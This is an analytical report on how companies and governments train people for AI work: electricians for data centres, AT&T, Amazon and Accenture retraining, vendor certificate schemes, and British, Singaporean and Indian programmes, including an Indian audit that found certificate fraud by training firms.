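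Other countries are trying to attract the people these policies put off. Since October 2025, China has offered a K visa to young foreigners with a background in science or technology, without requiring a Chinese employer to sponsor them. Canada promised a faster route for H-1B holders in its 2025 budget, and the European Union set aside €500 million for 2025 to 2027 to attract researchers. These measures help people who already want to move, but they do less to persuade frontier researchers, who also want colleagues at their level and enough chips. Few places outside the United States and China offer both.

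### Electricians

The *AI Talent Report* (2025), from the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, counts both the people who write algorithms and those who run data centres as AI talent. The people who build data centres are more numerous and need no AI skills. Of these workers, technology companies mention electricians most. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said in 2025 that the United States would have to recruit and train half a million new electricians over the next decade.

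Smith's number works out to 50,000 electricians a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics already projects about 81,000 openings for electricians each year from 2024 to 2034, in an occupation of roughly 800,000, mostly to replace those who retire or leave. Smith's number therefore measures how many people the trade must hire, and is a poor guide to how many posts will stay empty. The same problem affects a much-quoted estimate from the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors that American construction needed 349,000 extra workers in 2026. The group derives such figures from expected building spending, and they cover every trade, from roofers to crane operators.

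Still, electricians take a long time to train. An American apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year alongside classes. A large data centre can be built in two years, so most people who start an apprenticeship when a company announces the project will qualify after it has opened. Apprentices do useful work from the first year, but they need qualified electricians to supervise them, and the busiest sites have few to spare.

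Google announced in April 2025 that it would fund the electrical training ALLIANCE, which a union and a contractors' association run together, to train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices by 2030. The 100,000 are mostly people already in the trade who will learn to use AI tools, which may make them faster but won't increase the number of workers. The 30,000 apprentices come to about 6,000 a year, or 7% of the projected openings, and many of them will still be training in 2030. Google said the programme could increase the supply of new electrical workers by 70%, which can only be true of some narrower group than the whole trade.

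AI companies can probably get the electricians they need by paying more. In an invented example, a data centre costs $40 billion, most of it for chips, and employs 2,000 electricians for two years at $150,000 a year each, including overtime. Their pay comes to $600 million, or 1.5% of the total, so doubling it would add only 1.5% to the cost of the project. House builders and hospitals can't afford such an increase as easily, so they may run short of electricians instead.

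In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. It lists the main limits on them as delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, and does not include electricians. More electricians would not relieve those equipment shortages, but they could shorten some of the grid delays, because electricians and line workers build substations and lines. The grid delays may therefore partly reflect a labour shortage. But the agency also finds that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support. Where that is the obstacle, a company with enough electricians to finish a data centre sooner would still have to wait for power.

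Which of these limits matters most can differ from site to site. A developer that generates its own electricity in a remote part of Texas avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it has to persuade thousands of electricians to live there for two years. Training more electricians is a fairly safe investment, because they can wire houses, factories and substations if data-centre construction slows before today's apprentices qualify.

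## What are companies doing to train people?

Companies have mostly responded to complaints about AI skills by offering courses. OpenAI wants to certify 10 million Americans, Microsoft wants 20 million people to earn an AI credential, and the consulting firm Accenture has trained more than 550,000 of its own staff. These figures don't show which programme is the biggest, because each company counts people at a different stage.

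A company can count everyone it has reached, including people who only opened a web page or sat through a talk. It can count those who enrolled in a course, those who finished it, or those who passed a test at the end. Or it can count those who moved to a new task or job that uses what they learned. The number usually shrinks at every stage, as in this invented example of a free online course:

| Stage | People |
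|---|---|
| Reached | 1,000,000 |
| Enrolled | 200,000 |
| Finished | 30,000 |
| Passed a test | 20,000 |
| Moved to a new task or job | 2,000 |

The company could truthfully announce either a million learners or 2,000. If the aim is to relieve a shortage of AI specialists, only the 2,000 matter, because a post stays empty until someone can do the work. For AI literacy, a good test result is nearly enough, since an accountant who can catch a chatbot's mistakes can use that skill in their current job.

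### AT&T's retraining programme

AT&T, the American telephone company, began to retrain much of its workforce around 2013. Fortune's *Can AT&T Retrain 100,000 People?* suggested that the programme could be a model for other businesses. The company was replacing the hardware that routes calls and data with software. It planned to run 75% of its network that way by 2020, up from 5.7% in 2015, which would leave little work for many of the people who installed and maintained the old equipment. According to the Project Management Institute's *Inner Strength*, more than 100,000 of AT&T's 250,000 employees had hardware-related jobs that would probably disappear. Only half of all staff had the scientific and technical skills its work required.

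AT&T launched a $1 billion programme to retrain 100,000 people by 2020, or $10,000 each. Its head of human resources said that if the company hired software engineers instead, it would "probably pay through the nose" and still not get enough of them.

Lumen Learning, a textbook publisher, describes how the programme worked, drawing on a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article co-written by AT&T's chief strategy officer. Managers listed the skills the company would need, compared them with those their staff had, and wrote profiles of future roles. AT&T also merged 250 roles into 80, so that someone who learned the skills for one role could apply for more posts. Employees then used an online platform to see which skills they lacked for a given job and which courses taught them. A worker who wanted to become a data scientist, for example, could check whether AT&T was hiring more of them and follow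 a link to the training.

The courses varied widely in length. Some internal lessons were ten-minute videos or podcasts, according to Brunswick Group's *John Palmer, AT&T’s Chief Learning Officer, describes the challenges and rewards*. A "nanodegree" from the online school Udacity took four to nine months, and Georgia Tech offered a full online master's degree in computer science. Employees who wanted new roles had to study in their own time and sometimes pay part of the cost, much as Becker would have expected for general training.

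Three years into its retraining programme, AT&T estimated that 140,000 employees were enrolled. Telecompetitor, a trade publication, reports that employees had finished more than 2 million courses, or about 13 for each of the 150,000 employees AT&T had targeted. How much training this represents depends on the length of the courses.

AT&T's programme is more informative than most because the company also published figures on people who moved to new jobs. Over five months in early 2016, retrained employees filled half of the company's technology management jobs and received 47% of promotions. But the 140,000 people in retraining were half of the workforce, which Electronic Design's *As legacy businesses fade, AT&T looks to retraining* (2016) puts at 280,000. If "retrained" meant everyone in the programme, they would have received about half of the promotions even if retraining had no effect.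 AT&T also filled about half of all its vacancies internally, so filling half of the technology management jobs that way was normal. It may still have been an achievement, because the company had thought its own people unqualified for those jobs.

The 47% looks better if "retrained" meant only people who had finished their courses. If they made up a fifth of staff, for instance, they would have been about three and a half times as likely as others to be promoted. But they had chosen to study in their own time, and employees who do that are probably more ambitious than their colleagues, so some would have been promoted anyway. The promotions were not necessarily in technical work either, because the retraining also covered marketing, finance and human resources, according to Chief Learning Officer's *Learning on the Line*.

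AT&T's retraining programme did not protect its workforce as a whole. Fortune had hoped that it would help avoid thousands of layoffs, but the number of employees fell from about 268,000 at the end of 2018 to about 231,000 two years later. This doesn't prove that the retraining failed, because AT&T was also losing landline and satellite television customers, and the people who retrained may have been more likely to stay. Randall Stephenson, then AT&T's chief executive, gave the programme a B+.

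### Amazon's pledges

Amazon promised in 2019 to spend $700 million on retraining 100,000 American employees by 2025. In 2021 it raised the figures to $1.2 billion and 300,000 employees. The budget per person fell from $7,000 to $4,000, and the larger promise was only to give employees access to training, which they might not use.

The programmes under the pledge also had very different aims. Amazon Technical Academy turned employees without a technical background into software engineers in about nine months. Career Choice paid warehouse workers' tuition fees, including for training in jobs that Amazon doesn't offer, such as nursing. Training a warehouse worker as a nurse probably benefits the worker a great deal, but it doesn't increase the supply of software engineers. Amazon's announcement in October 2025 that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs is weak evidence about the results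 of the training, because much of it was for warehouse staff.

### Accenture's training and dismissals

Accenture has a more direct reason than most employers to train its staff in AI, because it charges clients for its consultants' time and many clients now want help with AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of staff trained in generative AI rose from 30 in November 2022 to over 550,000 by August 2025. The training covered fundamentals, according to Briefly's *Accenture is cutting staff it can't retrain in the age of AI*, so most of these people gained AI literacy rather than specialist skills. Accenture then began teaching its whole staff of more than 700,000 the basics of AI agents, which are systems that can carry out complex tasks by themselves (Bloomberg, *Accenture to Train 700,000 Staffers to Use Agentic AI Technology*, 2025).

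Accenture spent $1 billion on training across all subjects in that financial year, and its staff spent about 47 million hours on it. That is roughly $1,300 and 60 hours for each of its 779,000 employees.

Accenture (2025) also told its shareholders that it had about 77,000 AI and data specialists, against a goal of 80,000 by August 2026. This count includes people it hired or gained through acquisitions as well as those it trained. In the same year, it spent $1.5 billion buying 23 companies, partly for their skills, which was more than it spent on training. We therefore can't tell from this count how many ordinary consultants became specialists.

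In September 2025, Accenture said it was dismissing staff it saw no realistic way to retrain. *Accenture’s $865 million reinvention includes saying goodbye to people* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that the reorganisation would cost up to $865 million and save more than $1 billion. The $865 million covers restructuring, including the sale of two businesses, though people sometimes mistake it for a training budget.

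It is unclear how many people Accenture dismissed. Its headcount fell from about 791,000 to 779,000 in three months, but it had been about 774,000 a year earlier, according to the brokerage Webull. Voluntary attrition was 14%, so around 109,000 people a year quit. With that much turnover, a company can shrink by 12,000 in a quarter by replacing fewer of the people who leave, and it can also dismiss many people without shrinking.

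Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, attributed the dismissals to a "compressed" timeline. Many of the people who left could presumably have learned new skills, but not as fast or as cheaply as the company wanted. Suppose a consultant paid $100,000 a year needs a year of study to become a data engineer and earns the firm nothing during that time. Retraining that consultant costs at least $100,000. If a trained data engineer costs $20,000 a year more than a consultant, the firm would need to keep the retrained consultant for five years to break even. But hiring the engineer from another employer would not add to the total supply of engineers.

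*Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that a year later Accenture was earning more revenue per employee and planned to keep hiring, though more slowly. Training may have contributed to this, but Sweet credited AI, which lets the company do more work with fewer new hires.

### Free and cheap courses for the public

Technology companies also train people they don't employ. Their programmes are mostly short, and the largest targets concern AI literacy.

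| Programme | Target | What learners take |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Elevate | 20 million people with an AI credential by mid-2027 | Credentials at several levels, starting with the basics |
| IBM SkillsBuild | 2 million people trained in AI by the end of 2026 | Free online courses and projects |
| Google's AI courses | 1 million Americans, through a charitable fund | AI Essentials: under ten hours, $49 |
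| OpenAI certificates | 10 million Americans certified by 2030 | A course inside ChatGPT, then further courses and a project |

When it launched Elevate, Microsoft (2025) promised more than $4 billion over five years to schools, colleges and charities. That would be about $200 for each of the 20 million credentials, but the $4 billion has other purposes too, and Microsoft will give some of it as AI and cloud services. A company can value such gifts at its normal prices, even if providing them costs much less.

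Elevate's national targets are easy to confuse with the global one. Microsoft (2026) also wants to give 20 million people in India AI skills by 2030, and to train 2 million teachers. In the United Arab Emirates, Microsoft (2025) promised to train a million people, but the programmes it described, for more than 250,000 students and university staff and 55,000 government employees, would cover less than a third of that number.

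IBM has promised to train 30 million people in skills of all kinds by 2030, 2 million people in AI by the end of 2026, and 2 million Americans in AI by 2028. These promises overlap, so an American student who took one AI course this year could count towards all three.

Google charges for its main introductory course but offers some training for free. In 2024 its charitable arm announced a $75 million fund to teach AI skills to a million Americans, or $75 each. Google's longer Career Certificates take three to six months of part-time study. More than a million people have earned one, which is stronger evidence than a count of visitors, though mostly in subjects such as IT support and data analysis.

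OpenAI says its free online school, OpenAI Academy, had connected more than 2 million people with courses, workshops and other learners by September 2025. A year later, *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026) reported that more than 4 million people had engaged with its material. That count may include people who read only one page of a course. To earn a badge, learners must score at least 80% in a test, according to Blake (2026) in *OpenAI Academy Adds Four Role-Based Learning Paths*.

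OpenAI (2025) launched a separate certificate scheme, AI Foundations, in December 2025 with employers such as Walmart, John Deere and Accenture. Learners practise real tasks in ChatGPT, which also tutors them and comments on their work, and they get a certificate when they finish the course. Nayak, testifying to the US Congress for OpenAI, said that full certification also requires more courses and a practical project. If the shorter certificate counts towards the 10 million target, the target is much easier to meet, but OpenAI would still have to award about 2 million certificates a year.

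*OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges* (Haranas, 2026) reports that people at OpenAI's partner firms, which help customers use its products, had earned 300,000 training badges by November 2026. That is an average of 120 per firm. The firms are spread around the world and one person may hold several badges, so the figure is a poor measure of progress towards certifying 10 million Americans.

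Budgets show how different these programmes are from AT&T's:

| Programme | Budget | People | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | $1 billion | 100,000 | $10,000 |
| Amazon, 2021 pledge | $1.2 billion | 300,000 | $4,000 |
| Accenture, all training | $1 billion a year | 779,000 | About $1,300 a year |
| Google's charitable fund | $75 million | 1 million | $75 |
| OpenAI and the King's Trust | £1 million | Up to 25,000 | £40 |

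The last row shows OpenAI's scheme with a British youth charity, announced in November 2026. It gives priority to young people who are not in work or education. A programme with $75 or £40 per person is unlikely to do what AT&T attempted with $10,000. Still, £40 may pay for a few hours of group teaching, and an online course can be useful even if it costs almost nothing per learner.

### Why vendors pay for general training

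Employers underinvest in general training because a rival can hire the person they trained. A company that sells AI doesn't have this problem. If a worker learns to use ChatGPT at one firm and then moves to another, OpenAI keeps its customer, and the worker may persuade the new employer to buy ChatGPT too.

The courses can pay for themselves even if few learners become customers. Suppose a vendor spends $3 per learner and earns $10 a month from each subscriber after its own costs. If one learner in 20 subscribes for six months because of the course, the vendor breaks even:

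$$\frac{1}{20} \times 6 \times \$10 = \$3$$

Microsoft promotes its products alongside its training. When it introduced Elevate's programme for teachers, it also offered university students 12 free months of both Microsoft 365 Premium and a LinkedIn subscription. Students who get used to the software may pay for it when the year ends. Microsoft described Elevate as a business and promised to reinvest part of the profits in charitable programmes.

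The courses can still be useful. People who learn to write clear instructions for one chatbot can use that skill with another, and a vendor can afford to teach millions of people whom no employer would train. The commercial motive probably affects what the courses leave out, since a vendor has little reason to explain that a rival's product is cheaper or that a task would be better done without AI. OpenAI's course for schoolteachers covers how ChatGPT works, how to navigate it and how to use it for lessons and paperwork.

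A vendor gains from making its tests easy, since more people pass and its announcements sound better. OpenAI has brought in outside organisations to guard against this, including ETS, which runs the TOEFL English exam. OpenAI also has some commercial interest in teaching people to check a chatbot's answers, because a customer who sends out a figure the chatbot invented may cancel the subscription. An experiment with invented CVs by Stephany and colleagues suggests that recruiters are unconvinced that certificates add much.

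### What ordinary employers do

Sweet says that companies are "investing in AI, but they're not investing in the skilling and training". Accenture earns money by helping companies fix that problem, but surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York support the claim to some extent. The bank asks firms in New York and northern New Jersey each August whether they use AI and whether they are retraining workers because of it. Ma (2025), in *You’re much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI*, gives the retraining figures for 2024 and 2025, and Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), from the bank's research blog, gives the latest. Multiplying the two shares gives retraining among all service firms:

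| Year | Service firms using AI | Retraining, of firms using AI | Retraining, of all service firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| 2025 | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| 2026 | 61% | Just over a third | About 21% |

The share of service firms that retrain workers has more than tripled in two years, but the increase since 2025 is entirely because more firms use AI. Firms that use it are no more likely to retrain workers than they were a year ago. Among manufacturers, 51% use AI, and just over a fifth of those retrain workers, which is about 11% of all manufacturers. The retraining figures leave out firms that don't use AI, although roughly a third of those firms say they lack staff with the technical skills to use it.

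Firms also train less than they intend to. In 2025, nearly half of the service firms using AI planned to retrain workers within six months, but in 2026 just over a third reported doing so. Many of these firms had only recently started to use AI, so they may not have retrained workers yet. Shepherd (2026), in *Tech firms are bullish on AI, but aren’t putting in the work*, describes a survey by the recruitment company Hays. Three in four technology employers were investing in AI and automation, but only 38% planned to upskill staff for it. Half said that AI, machine learning or data science was the hardest skill to recruit. Hays earns its fees from employers who recruit, so it benefits when they worry about shortages.

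Most of what the New York Fed calls "retraining" is upskilling. Firms teach people to use chatbots, write better prompts and automate routine tasks in the jobs they already have. One firm uses AI for its incoming and outgoing payments, with a person overseeing it. Many firms also teach staff to check AI's output, protect confidential data and avoid relying on AI too much. The training ranges from formal workshops to colleagues showing each other what they have tried. Some of it costs almost nothing, and a firm may not think to report it as training.

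Low rates of training look less alarming given how few people use AI within each firm. Among New York-area firms that have adopted AI, the median share of workers using it is 17% in services and 7% in manufacturing. A 50-person firm where eight people use a chatbot may reasonably decide that it doesn't need a training course.

Workers report even less training than firms do. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) describes a national US survey from November 2025 in which 15.9% of employed people said their employer offered any AI training, while 38% considered such training important. The OECD's higher figure, that more than half of workers who use AI have had employer-funded training, covers only users. In the US survey, 39% of workers had used AI at work in the past year. If half of them had received training, that would be about 20% of all workers, which is not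 far from 15.9%.

The survey also asked workers without access to training how much of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job that offered a lot of training. The average answer was 11.4%, or nearly $7,000 a year on a salary of $60,000. But 61% would give up nothing, so a minority with very high answers pulled up the average. Those answers are hard to take literally when OpenAI's courses are free and Google's costs $49. Perhaps these workers want paid time to learn, or a job in which AI skills lead to something better. Workers who did not consider training important most often said they didn't expect to use AI in their jobs.

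Workers who already had access to training wanted an average pay rise of 24.2% to give it up. Liberty Street Economics suggests this is because people dislike losing a benefit more than they like gaining it, and because employers offer training mostly in jobs where AI is useful. If the second explanation is right, extending the same courses to other workers would bring smaller gains.

Workers without a degree would give up more of their salary for AI training than graduates would, but they are among the least likely to be offered it. Free courses could help them, but a warehouse worker has to take the course in the evening and may have no task at work to apply it to, whereas a graduate in an office can try out a lesson on the day's work.

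## What are governments doing to train people?

Governments can train people whom employers tend to leave out, such as the unemployed, the staff of small firms and workers without a degree. Britain, Singapore, India and the United States are trying to do this for AI in quite different ways. Britain offers every adult free short courses. Singapore gives citizens credit to spend on training and runs a small apprenticeship for AI specialists. India funds courses, fellowships and laboratories through two ministries. The US government mostly issues guidance and encourages states to spend money they already have.

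Every government has to choose between teaching many people a little and teaching a few people a lot. Singapore's apprenticeship lasts nine months, or about 1,500 hours of full-time work. The shortest British courses take 20 minutes, so 4,500 people could each take one in the same total number of hours. A course that short might help people use a chatbot a little better, but it won't teach them to build an AI system.

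### Britain's ten million workers

The British government wants 10 million workers, roughly three in ten, to learn AI skills by 2030 through a programme called AI Skills Boost. It raised the target from 7.5 million on 28 January 2026, according to the *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026). PwC UK (2026) said it would help deliver the programme. PwC designed the programme's website, the AI Skills Hub, with the public agency Innovate UK. Any adult can take a course there and earn a government-backed virtual badge.

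*UK Launches Free AI Training to Prepare 10 Million Workers* (McCann, 2026) reports that the programme's partners include Google, IBM and Amazon Web Services, and that its courses run from 20 minutes to nine hours. The courses cover everyday tasks such as drafting text. Enterprise Nation, a network for small businesses, says at least 2 million of the 10 million workers should come from small and medium-sized firms.

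The target is a poor guide to how much people will learn. If all 10 million took a 20-minute course, they would study for a total of 3.3 million hours, about a fourteenth of the time Accenture's staff spent on training in a single year. If they all took a nine-hour course instead, the total would be 90 million hours. As long as the shortest courses count, the government could say it had met the target in either case. It also needs to count people rather than courses, because one worker could take five short ones.

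Skills England, a government agency set up in 2025, identifies which skills the country lacks and helps to shape training to match. Its main contribution to AI Skills Boost is a benchmark for the basic AI skills people need at work, which the free courses are supposed to teach. Without the benchmark, a partner that sells AI could present a product demonstration as training.

In *AI Skills Boost*, the agency's chair, Phil Smith (2026), repeats the argument that too many people lack digital and AI skills, and that this holds Britain back from the £400 billion AI could add to the economy by 2030. The Learning and Work Institute, a British research charity, estimates a gain of up to £80 billion by 2035, net of losses. The two figures may measure different things, but a fivefold gap is a good reason not to base a training budget on either.

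The budget is small for a target of this size. In June 2026 the government launched a £200 million fund for AI skills and adoption, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026). Even if all of it went on training the 10 million people, that would be £20 each. The programme can run on this budget because companies supply many of the courses.

Some of the newer schemes try to reach people who would never visit the website. Four projects in Barnsley will share just over £800,000 to teach practical AI skills to care workers, builders and women returning to work (Cabinet Office, *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders to gain practical AI*, 2026). On 1 December the government announced a partnership with 17 technology and finance firms, which will offer small businesses free training and discounts of up to 95% on AI and other digital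 tools (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses*, 2026). The discounts may help more than the training for firms that say AI is too expensive, although they also help the vendors find customers.

Britain also has longer training, on a far smaller scale. Large employers pay a payroll charge, the Growth and Skills Levy, which they can spend on approved training. The bank Lloyds plans to use its levy money to fund 500 AI apprenticeships at small businesses over two years, according to EconoTimes' *Lloyds to Fund 500 AI Skills Apprenticeships for Small UK Businesses* (2026). Small firms can seldom afford to train beginners, so it makes sense for a large company to pay. AI Skills Boost, by comparison, aims to reach 10 million workers.

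### A tax credit for British employers

The Learning and Work Institute thinks the government should do more to get employers to pay for training. *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026) summarises the September 2026 report that the institute wrote with the Rigby Foundation. A quarter of large firms use AI extensively, compared with 11% of small ones, and 26% of small organisations don't use it at all, compared with 3% of large ones. The institute blames long-standing weaknesses in the skills system. It recommends stronger incentives for employers, better training for managers, more flexible technical qualifications and better information about which skills firms need.

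The proposed incentive is a Skills Tax Credit, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion*. British companies can already deduct training costs from their taxable profits, like other costs. A credit would also take a share of the spending off their tax bill. Suppose the share is 20%, so that a £5,000 course costs the firm £4,000. If the firm expects to gain £4,300 from the course before the worker leaves or asks for more money, it would pay for the course only with the credit. The credit therefore makes up for some of the poaching risk that Becker described.

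A training credit has a clear advantage over a free public course because employers choose training for work they need done, so employees can use what they learn straight away. Employers could also claim the credit for specialist training, which AI Skills Boost doesn't provide.

The main objection is that much of the money would go to firms for training they would have paid for anyway. If the credit covers a share $c$ of training costs and causes firms to increase their spending by a share $x$, each extra pound of training costs the government

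$$\frac{c(1+x)}{x}$$

Say firms spend £100 million a year on AI training, and a 20% credit raises that to £115 million. The government pays out £23 million for £15 million of extra training, so each extra pound of training costs it £1.53. That cost would fall below £1 only if the credit raised spending by more than 25%. The government could get more for its money by paying only for spending above last year's level, but then firms that have spent a lot on training for years would get less than firms that have just started.

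A tax credit for training also gives firms a reason to describe ordinary meetings as training. A small firm with no taxable profit gains nothing unless the government pays the credit in cash. The £80 billion is an estimate of what AI could add to the economy, not of what the credit would add, so it doesn't show whether the credit is worth having.

### Singapore's credits and apprentices

Singapore leaves more of the choice to the worker. Its national SkillsFuture programme gives citizens credit to spend on approved courses, including courses in AI. This helps people whose employers won't train them, but they have to judge which courses are good. Learners rate each course in a survey, and the government publishes the ratings to help others choose.

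SkillsFuture also has longer programmes for people who want to change careers. About 8,000 people completed one in information and communication technology between June 2022 and March 2025. The Singapore Ministry of Education's *Outcomes and Effectiveness of AI-Related SkillsFuture Programmes* (2026) reports that 44% of them, or about 3,500, found a new role or job within six months.

A 44% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar people found new jobs without the programme. The ministry published it in answer to a member of parliament's question about jobs in AI, but the figure covers technology courses of all kinds, and the new jobs need not be in technology. The ministry doesn't track what these people earn because, it says, many factors affect wages, though the same is true of whether someone finds a job, which it does track. Wage data would at least show whether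 people had moved to better-paid work. Currently, a laid-off bank clerk who takes a worse-paid job on a help desk counts as a success. The ministry generally doesn't track jobs after short courses, which it says are meant to help people in their present work.

The AI Apprenticeship Programme trains future AI specialists. Applicants must pass a technical test and an interview. AI Singapore, the national body that runs the programme, gives apprentices about three months of intensive training and then puts them on a real project for six months (AI Singapore's *Kickstart Your AI Career*). Companies commission the projects, and AI Singapore's engineers supervise the work.

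Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in February 2026 that the programme had produced over 400 AI practitioners since 2018, or roughly 50 a year. More than 85% took AI engineering jobs across the economy, and the rest joined AI Singapore. An extra US$50 million announced in 2022 paid for both the programme's expansion and a research fellowship, so the cost per apprentice is unclear.

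If these figures are right, everyone who completed the apprenticeship found a job in AI. Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, doubted whether the results reflected real demand. He asked how many of each year's graduates AI Singapore had hired itself, and whether its claimed placement rate of over 90% counted them. MDDI (2026) only referred him to its answer from the day before, which has no yearly figures. If about 85% took jobs elsewhere, a rate of over 90% probably includes some of AI Singapore's own hires. Those graduates do real work, helping to run later projects, but their jobs are weaker evidence of demand from employers than jobs elsewhere would be.

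Even 85% would be a very good result. It fits what British employers said about wanting people who have already used AI in a business, because apprentices leave with six months of that experience. But the entry test makes the result less impressive, because people who can pass it might have found AI jobs anyway.

Singapore is now expanding its support for both AI practitioners and companies that use AI. In 2025 it announced two more programmes with 400 places for practitioners, according to Temus' *Supporting the Future of AI Talent in Singapore*, which would match the number the apprenticeship has produced so far. In March 2026 it launched the National AI Impact Programme, which is meant to help 10,000 companies build AI into their work within three years (Rahmat Lim's *National AI Impact Programme launched to strengthen Singapore's AI capabilities* (2026)). It includes a bootcamp for business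 leaders. That may be a better use of money than more courses for their staff, given the evidence that managers influence whether employees use AI and that start-ups gained from learning where to apply it.

### India's fellowships and certificates

India has the most ambitious plans of the four countries for training specialists, but has so far fallen well short of them. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about ₹104 billion over five years, of which ₹8.8 billion (roughly $100 million) goes to a skills programme called FutureSkills. The programme aims to support 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates who work on AI (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

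Sachdeva, writing for the Indian think tank IMPRI, compares the targets with the fellowships awarded:

| Students | Fellowships awarded | Target | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | 288 | 8,000 | 3.6% |
| Postgraduate | 145 | 5,000 | 2.9% |
| Doctoral | 228 | 500 | 45.6% |

These add up to 661, although Sachdeva gives the total as 680 and Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation* gives it as 686. Whichever figure is right, the programme has reached about 5% of its target. Sachdeva suggests that one cause of the shortfall is a rule that restricts the fellowships to the 50 top-ranked institutions. But Vikaspedia counts fellows at 178 institutions, so the government must have relaxed the rule or made exceptions.

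Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle. An undergraduate receives ₹100,000 (about $1,100) and a master's student ₹200,000, according to Outlook Business' *MeitY Invites Nominations for AI Fellowships from Premier Institutes Under IndiaAI Mission*. Filling all 13,000 of those places would cost about ₹1.8 billion, a fifth of the FutureSkills budget.

The programme has done better at opening laboratories. It planned 27 in smaller cities, each eligible for about ₹6.9 million over three years (Bose (2025), in *IndiaAI approves 27 data labs in tier 2 and 3 cities*), and Sachdeva counts 31, with another 543 approved at technical colleges. But of the 5,544 people who registered for courses in data annotation and data curation, only 1,249 (23%) earned a certificate. These courses prepare people for fairly junior work, since annotation means labelling the examples that AI systems learn from.

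Online courses have similar dropout rates. On FutureSkills PRIME, a national website for technology training, 1.86 million people had signed up and 337,000 (18%) had completed a course, according to Free Press Journal's *AI to create new job opportunities*. That completion rate is higher than in the previous section's hypothetical example of a free course, but the website's courses cover ten technologies, not only AI.

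A different ministry teaches AI through the main scheme of the Skill India programme, the Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), which offers free vocational courses. Business Standard's *No AI skills gap assessment; 47.6% of PMKVY's AI candidates certified* (2026) gives the results for AI-related jobs up to the end of June 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of those enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 53,449 | 100% |
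| Trained | 39,104 | 73% |
| Assessed | 28,345 | 53% |
| Certified | 25,466 | 48% |

Most of the people who enrolled but have no certificate have not taken the test, which 90% of those who take it pass. Some of them may still be studying or waiting for an assessment. Only 32% of people who enrolled as data quality analysts have a certificate, compared with 62% of those who enrolled as machine-learning engineers. That makes about 5,600 newly certified machine-learning engineers, 14 times as many people as Singapore's apprenticeship has trained since 2018. But few employers are likely to regard the two qualifications as equal, because short courses in earlier phases of PMKVY lasted 200 to 600 hours and many of the students had dropped out of school or college.

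India is training tens of thousands of people for AI jobs without knowing how many such jobs there are. The minister responsible told parliament in August 2026 that there had not been "a specific assessment of demand for AI-related skills".

### What India's auditors found

The Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, published an investigation of the first three phases of PMKVY in December 2025. It shows what can happen when a government sets itself a target for the number of people it trains. The investigation covers 2015 to 2022 and mostly concerns trades such as tailoring and retail, so it isn't evidence of problems with today's AI certificates.

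PMKVY issued about 11 million certificates in those years, for which the government released ₹102 billion. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025), nearly half of the certificates involved no training and recognised skills that people said they already had. In 2018, officials found that they would need another ₹66 billion to train as many people as planned. They cut the number of training places in the central part of the scheme from 3.95 million to 3 million, but increased the overall target by raising the number of cheaper certificates, which required no training, from 4 million to 6.8 million.

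One type of certificate was for employees of large, first-rate companies, which were presumed able to assess their own staff. The auditors examined the media and entertainment industry, which issued the most. One firm had certified 33,493 people as its employees, in jobs such as actor and camera operator, while its LinkedIn page listed between two and ten staff. Another firm, which designed exhibition stalls, certified 15,218 people for jobs including dancer. A cultural society submitted press reports with altered places and dates, and one of its events was dated 31 February, which does not exist.

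Inspectors were meant to catch such problems, but one reported 30 inspections across three states in a single day, and 45 inspection reports reused the same photographs as evidence of different training sessions. The ministry blamed a shared login and mix-ups during uploading.

The auditors also had trouble finding the people who held the certificates. In the second and third phases, the field for a bank account number was blank or contained obvious filler for 94.53% of 9.6 million participants. The auditors tried to contact 4,330 of them and got 171 replies, of which 131 came from a single email address or from the training companies. The ministry answered that many participants were farmers, builders and other informal workers unlikely to have an email address, and that it paid them through accounts linked to their national identity number. That is a fair explanation for much of the missing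 data, which is not in itself proof of fraud, but it doesn't explain the altered press reports.

The way the government paid training companies made this kind of abuse worthwhile. In the second and largest phase, a company received 50% of its fee when people enrolled, 30% when they earned a certificate and the last 20% only if they found work. A company that trains 100 people at ₹10,000 each would therefore earn ₹800,000 if all of them got a certificate and none got a job. If it found jobs for 40 of them, and the last payment was proportional to the number who found work, it would earn another ₹80,000, or ₹2,000 per job. If finding someone a job cost more than that, the company would do better to enrol another class. In the end, 41% of the people who earned a certificate through short courses or special projects found jobs.

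Governments could instead pay training companies mainly for placing trainees in jobs, but companies can forge the evidence. In Kerala, auditors checked job letters from two training companies with the three employers named on them. The employers had hired only five of the 49 people supposedly placed with them, and had not issued letters for the others. A larger payment for placements would make forgery more profitable and encourage companies to enrol only people who would find work easily. Paying for results therefore works only if someone checks them against a source that the training company doesn't control, such as payroll or tax records.

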